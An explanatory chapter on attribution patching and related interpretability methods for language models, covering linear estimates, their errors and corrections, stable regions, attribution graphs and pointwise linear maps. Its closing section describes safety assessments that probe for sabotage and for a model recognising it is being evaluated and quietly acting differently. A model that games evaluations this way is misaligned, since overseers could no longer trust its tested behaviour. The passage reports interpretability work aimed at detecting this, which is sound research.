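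## Attribution patching in language models, where linearity is only approximate

A certified radius requires a neighbourhood in which the gradient is constant. Current language models have no such neighbourhoods, because their gradients change with any change in the input, however slight. A gradient therefore only approximates how a change inside the model affects its output, and no boundary marks where the approximation stops being good. Researchers use gradients anyway because these models have too many internal parts to test one at a time.

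### Why a language model has no linear regions

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*.

The units in the MLP layers are smooth. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, names SwiGLU in Llama 3, GELU in Gemma 3 and Swish in Qwen 3. In its simplest form, Swish multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input:

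$$\mathrm{Swish}(z)=z\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Its slope is 0.50 at $z=0$ and already 0.55 at $z=0.1$, so no stretch of the curve is straight.

Attention would rule out linear regions even if every MLP unit were a ReLU. Each position computes a query, a key and a value, all linear functions of its vector, and the layer outputs

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

The softmax turns the match between queries and keys into weights that add up to 1. Both the weights and the values $V$ depend on the input, so the layer multiplies one function of the input by another. Normalisation layers are also nonlinear. They divide a vector by a measure of its own spread, so doubling the vector leaves their output unchanged.

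### Activation patching and its linear estimate

*Activation patching* tests one component of a model directly, using two prompts that differ in a controlled way. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses an example in which Michael and Jessica go to a bar. In the first prompt, Michael gives a drink to someone, and the next word should be "Jessica". In the second, Ashley gives the drink to Michael. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the second. If the probability of "Jessica" falls, the component contributed to that answer.

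Let $a$ be the component's activation on the first prompt, $a'$ its activation on the second, and $M$ the score of interest as a function of that activation, with everything else in the first prompt left as it was. The effect of the patch is

$$\Delta=M(a')-M(a).$$

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

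*Attribution patching*, which they credit to Neel Nanda, replaces all these runs with a first-order estimate:

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla M(a)\cdot(a'-a).$$

Two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The formula is related to gradient times input, but is applied to an internal activation, with the second prompt as the reference point. It extrapolates a local slope across the whole distance between the two activations.

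The loan-scoring network shows how this can fail. At $A=(0.60,\,0.39)$ the slope in $x_2$ is zero. Suppose the second application is $(0.60,\,0.90)$, so the patch raises $x_2$ by 0.51. The estimated effect is $0\times0.51=0$. But the unit $h_2$ turns on after a small increase in $x_2$, and its output rises to 0.50. This changes the score from 0.60 to $-0.40$, so the true effect is $-1.0$.

The estimate also depends on where the researcher patches. The output of $h_2$ goes from 0 to 0.50, and the score changes with that output at a constant slope of $-2$, so patching the output instead of $x_2$ gives an estimate of exactly $-1.0$. Kramár and colleagues likewise patch neurons after their activation function, because the rest of the computation is then closer to linear.

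### Components that the estimate misses

Underestimates are more serious than overestimates. Researchers can catch an overestimate by checking the highest-ranked components with real activation patching, but nobody checks a component near the bottom of a list of billions. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these underestimates.

One is saturated attention. Suppose a head (one of the parallel units of an attention layer) splits its attention between two positions, and the first position's score is higher by 6. The softmax gives that position a weight of 0.998. If a patch makes the scores equal, the weight drops to 0.50. But the slope at the starting point is 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 0.015, about 3 percent of the true drop. The estimate fails for the same reason as at $A$, because the function is flat at the starting point and steep further along.

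Their correction, the QK fix, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for what comes after it:

$$\hat\Delta=\big(\text{attn}'-\text{attn}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial\,\text{attn}} .$$

Here $\text{attn}$ and $\text{attn}'$ are the attention weights before and after the patch. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation in total than two extra runs of the model.

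The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. If the direct effect is $+1.00$ and the indirect effect is $-0.90$, the true total is $0.10$. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent gives $1.00-0.99=0.01$, a tenth of the true total.

A technique called GradDrop disrupts the cancellation by recomputing the estimates once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and then averaging their absolute values. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00, which is too high but no longer hides the component. This takes one backward pass per layer, or about half that much computation if the software reuses intermediate results.

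Kramár and colleagues tested both corrections on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. They measured how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching random subsets of components or fixed blocks, and the corrected version, AtP\*, did better still. On a prompt asking which country a city is in, the QK fix accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. GradDrop recovered the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly, but its extra passes made it look worse on a measure of average compute. It also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation varies by prompt.

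The evidence for the cancellation account is mixed. If direct and indirect effects cancel, the direct effect should be much larger than the total. For two of the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

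Researchers can also check for large effects that the ranking missed. They patch random subsets of the components outside the top of the list, compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't, and derive an upper limit on the largest missed effect at a chosen level of confidence. This limit assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up. If they do, an overseer can rely on the limit without testing every component.

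### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, look for the source of the error in the shape of $M$ between the two activations. With $\delta=a'-a$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of the patch, so for small patches the quadratic term dominates. Adding that term to the estimate corrects most of the error. The full matrix would be far too large to compute, but the formula needs only its product with $\delta$, which software obtains by differentiating $\nabla M\cdot\delta$ once more.

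The quadratic term also yields a warning sign that requires no activation patching:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|} .$$

A value near zero suggests the first-order estimate is sound. If the value is near 1, the missing term is as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign.

The correction can overshoot for large patches, so Zhang and Wang also divide the path from $a$ to $a'$ into $K$ equal steps and apply the second-order formula at the start of each. For a smooth function, the bound on the remaining error is proportional to $1/K^2$.

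The loan-scoring example shows both the benefit and a limit. The second column of numbers below is for the same network with the ReLU in $h_2$ replaced by a softplus unit ($\beta=10$), which rounds off the corner. The patch again raises $x_2$ from 0.39 to 0.90.

| | ReLU | Softplus in $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | $-1.00$ | $-0.87$ |
| Attribution patching | $0$ | $-0.48$ |
| With the second-order correction | $0$ | $-1.13$ |
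| Second-order correction in five steps | $-0.82$ | $-0.88$ |

In the ReLU network, every second derivative inside a region is zero, so the correction adds nothing. Only taking several steps helps, because later steps start beyond the boundary. In the smooth network, the slope at $A$ contains some information about the bend ahead. The single correction overshoots, but five steps come within 0.01 of the true value. The warning sign works in this network, where $\tilde R=1.34$.

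Zhang and Wang tested models from five families, with between 124 million and 9 billion weights. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, recalling a fact, and choosing a year later than a given one. For the five components with the largest true effects, they measured the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of the results for attention heads:

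| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |
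| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too slow |

On the name task, the five-step version removes most of the error in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubles the error, because the patches are too large for the Taylor expansion to be accurate, and even five steps leave most of the original error. Integrated gradients along the path between the two activations are about as accurate as the five-step correction. For the largest models, they would take about 25 days of GPU time per task, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 hours for a single correction.

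The results for factual recall are much worse, and the pattern suggests that curvature isn't the whole explanation. By completeness, the gradients along the whole path add up to the true effect, so integrated gradients and the stepwise correction should both approach it as the steps get finer. In Gemma-2-2B, they instead stop at almost the same error, around 41 percent. Either the output changes too abruptly for five or ten steps to capture it, or part of the measured error has another source. Zhang and Wang's largest proportional gain, from 7.4 to 0.6 percent on the year task with Gemma-2-2B, also needs caution because, as they note, this model splits the two-digit numbers the task relies on into separate tokens.

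Their main diagnosis is that the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than from the patched unit's own curvature. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 percent. The diagnosis is hard to dispute for attention heads, because a head's output passes into the residual stream and can reach a nonlinear operation only after that.

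For MLP neurons, however, Zhang and Wang's correction removed 56 to 67 percent of the error when they patched before the activation function, but only 2 to 7 percent when they patched after it. They attribute the small gain to the later computation being nearly linear. If that is right, the neuron's own activation function must cause a good part of the error. They describe AtP\* as a local and therefore incomplete fix, but they did not compare it with their method numerically. The QK fix in AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly rather than correcting with local curvature.

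The correction requires separate passes for each component, so Zhang and Wang apply it only where $\tilde R$ is high. On GPT-2's name task, this selective version achieved 97 percent of the full correction's gain with 28 percent of the computation. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on $\tilde R$ caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64 percent of the estimates it flagged were false alarms. The threshold worked much better once they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects.

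Errors in attribution patching can cause someone to miss part of the mechanism they are trying to identify. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens has the seventh-largest true effect on the name task. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a list of the top 20 would have left it out. Its $\tilde R$ was 1.32, and the correction moved the head up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also mention a later method, Guided-AP, which learns the typical errors from a few exact patches and uses them to adjust the remaining estimates.

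### Regions as units of meaning

Exact regions don't exist in these models, but some researchers still use the idea that a model responds similarly to nearby activations. Black and colleagues call this view the *polytope lens*, after the geometric name for an activation region. They tested it on the image classifier InceptionV1 and on GPT-2. Because GPT-2 has smooth units, they recorded only whether each unit was above or below its threshold. The resulting codes resemble activation patterns, but they don't mark regions where the slope is constant.

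They expected groups of nearby regions to each have a single meaning, even where a neuron or a direction in activation space has several. When they grouped tokens by their codes, many groups made sense to a reader. One early group contained "http" and "https", and a later one contained different terms for the patients in a medical trial. But the directions they found with a standard factorisation method were also largely consistent in meaning. Regions are therefore a workable unit of description, but this experiment gives little reason to prefer them to directions.

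They also expected more boundaries between inputs with different meanings. In InceptionV1, the density of boundaries between the activations of two images was slightly but reliably higher when the images belonged to different classes. The gap widened in later layers and was absent before training.

A third expectation was that dense boundaries would mark the limit beyond which a direction loses its meaning. When Black and colleagues scaled an activation down towards zero, it did pass through a dense shell of boundaries. But when they scaled it up, the predicted class often changed where boundaries were sparse. A linear function can produce such changes on its own, as in the digit classifiers where a single region contained almost every class. Black and colleagues say they are unsure whether the approach's benefits justify giving up directions that have the same meaning everywhere.

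Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, define regions by the model's output instead. They took the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of two prompts, and moved in a straight line from one activation, $A$, to the other, $B$. (These letters are theirs and have nothing to do with the loan applicants.) At 50 points along the line, they measured how far the model's final activation had moved:

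$$d(\alpha)=\big\lVert F(A)-F(A+\alpha(B-A))\big\rVert .$$

For prompts with different continuations, the distance typically stayed almost flat, then jumped, then flattened again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas *stable regions*. They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. In untrained models, the distance rose almost evenly. They saw similar behaviour in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

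Stable regions are much larger than activation regions. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer alone changed sign between the two ends of paths that crossed a single jump. The number of sign changes is therefore a poor guide to how much the output changes, as Gamba and colleagues found for image classifiers.

In attribution patching, a gradient taken on one of the flat areas predicts that a patch will do almost nothing, even if the patch carries the activation over the jump and changes the next word. This is the failure at $A$ in the loan-scoring network, on a much larger scale.

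The examples from Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions correspond to differences in the final token, a narrower reading than the differences in meaning they propose. The pairs with the gentlest change consistently ended in the same token, and many had nothing else in common, such as a line about striking up a tune and another about selling furniture that both end in "the". The pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. After only one layer, the activation at the last position probably still reflects mainly which token is there. Their patches after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, where the activation can include more context, produced a smoother jump.

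In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) count sign changes in a small neighbourhood of an input, a version of the local complexity measured earlier in digit classifiers. They connect this measure with *massive activations*, a few values in a language model that grow far larger than the rest. In a ReLU layer, a very large value can push a representation away from the boundaries by making most pre-activations large too.

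To test this, they set the six largest activations in Pythia-160M to zero. The number of units switching near an input rose from about 2,480 to 3,260, while zeroing six random activations barely changed it. Zeroing the largest six also reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under small adversarial changes to the token vectors, from 6.6 to 1.0 percent. Accuracy halved too, so general damage to the model may explain some of the lost stability. Even the intact model was far from stable, with more than nine in ten predictions changing under attack.

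### Making a model linear by holding parts of it fixed

Researchers can instead freeze the nonlinear parts of the computation at their values for one prompt. The remaining computation is linear, so they can divide the output exactly among its causes.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) do this in Anthropic's *attribution graphs*. They first train a substitute for the MLP layers, made of *features*, which are units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They built substitutes for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features.

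The substitute alone is a rough copy. On test prompts where the original 18-layer model was right but not very confident, the largest substitute chose the same next token half the time. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms that supply whatever the features miss. They also copy the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation layers from the original run and hold them fixed.

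With these additions, every activation and output matches the original exactly on that prompt. The influence of one feature $s$ on another feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the first feature and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between them. The influences on a feature sum exactly to its pre-activation. The full graph can have millions of connections, so software prunes it. By default, this removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained.

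The match with the original is weaker evidence than it seems, because the error terms guarantee it, and the graph does not explain where those terms come from. The graph also treats attention patterns as given, so it misses any influence a word has by changing them. Given the name of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the first letter of its acronym, the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph traces each of those three letters to its word but gives "National" hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word matters mainly by changing where the model attends. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

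To test whether the original model works the way the graph describes, Ameisen and colleagues push the model's activations in the direction of a feature and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. The results were generally qualitatively consistent with the graph, with some deviations. An overseer should treat a graph as a hypothesis about one prompt until such a test has confirmed the route in question.

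Golden's method needs no substitute model and no extra training. It relies on the fact that each curved operation in many current models has the form $A(x)\cdot x$, a factor that depends on the input multiplied by the input itself. In Swish, the factor is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. In attention, it is the set of attention weights, and in normalisation it is the division by the spread. Golden holds all these factors at their values for one prompt $x^*$ and differentiates what is left. The result is one matrix per token, and together they reproduce the model's final vector:

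$$y^*=\sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^* .$$

For models with up to 14 billion weights, the relative error is below $10^{-13}$, close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. The method requires linear layers without bias terms, so no constant is left over, unlike in the loan-scoring network.

This exactness holds only at a single point. Golden describes the map as "pointwise" linear and says that it changes drastically a short distance away. Even for small changes, the ordinary gradient is a better linear approximation. At $z=1$, Swish outputs 0.731, and the frozen version is the line $0.731z$. At $z=1.1$, Swish outputs 0.825, the ordinary gradient predicts 0.824 and the frozen version gives 0.804. The frozen version underestimates the change in output by more than a fifth because it holds the factor multiplying $z$ at 0.731.

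Reproducing one output is also an easy test to pass. In Llama 3.2 3B, each token's vector has 3,072 numbers, so each matrix has more than 9 million entries. The output supplies only 3,072 equations, so infinitely many other matrices would fit equally well. The case for these particular matrices depends on how Golden derives them and whether they predict anything else.

Golden reports that the strongest directions in the matrices correspond to recognisable words. For a prompt about the bridge out of Marin, near San Francisco, they include "bridge", "highway" and plausible next words such as "most". Golden also took a matrix computed partway through the model for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the vectors of an unrelated prompt and mixed the result into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued a sentence about a painting by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. The three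 published examples show that the matrix carries the concept, but they don't test whether it can be used to identify correctly which words in the original prompt led to the output. A direct test would change one of those words and compare the model's new output with the prediction from the matrix.

Golden argues that behaviour close to the input matters less for language models, because real prompts contain whole tokens, not the points between them. This is a fair reply to worries about tiny perturbations, but it makes the problem harder for an overseer. Replacing a word changes the input by a large amount, and the local linear map may not predict the model's output after a change that size.

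### Use in safety assessments

Developers have begun to include some of these methods in the assessments they publish with new models. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic lists attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles among the interpretability methods it experimented with while assessing the model's alignment. It calls them "practical tools" and used them to supplement tests of the model's behaviour, such as tests for sabotage and for whether the model recognises that it is being evaluated.

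A model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently without mentioning it, so its behaviour alone can mislead. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic approached this problem with Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers looked for signs of unspoken awareness in the model's internal activations, then suppressed those representations and checked whether the behaviour changed. Because they intervened on the real model, the result does not depend on a linear estimate of the intervention's effect.
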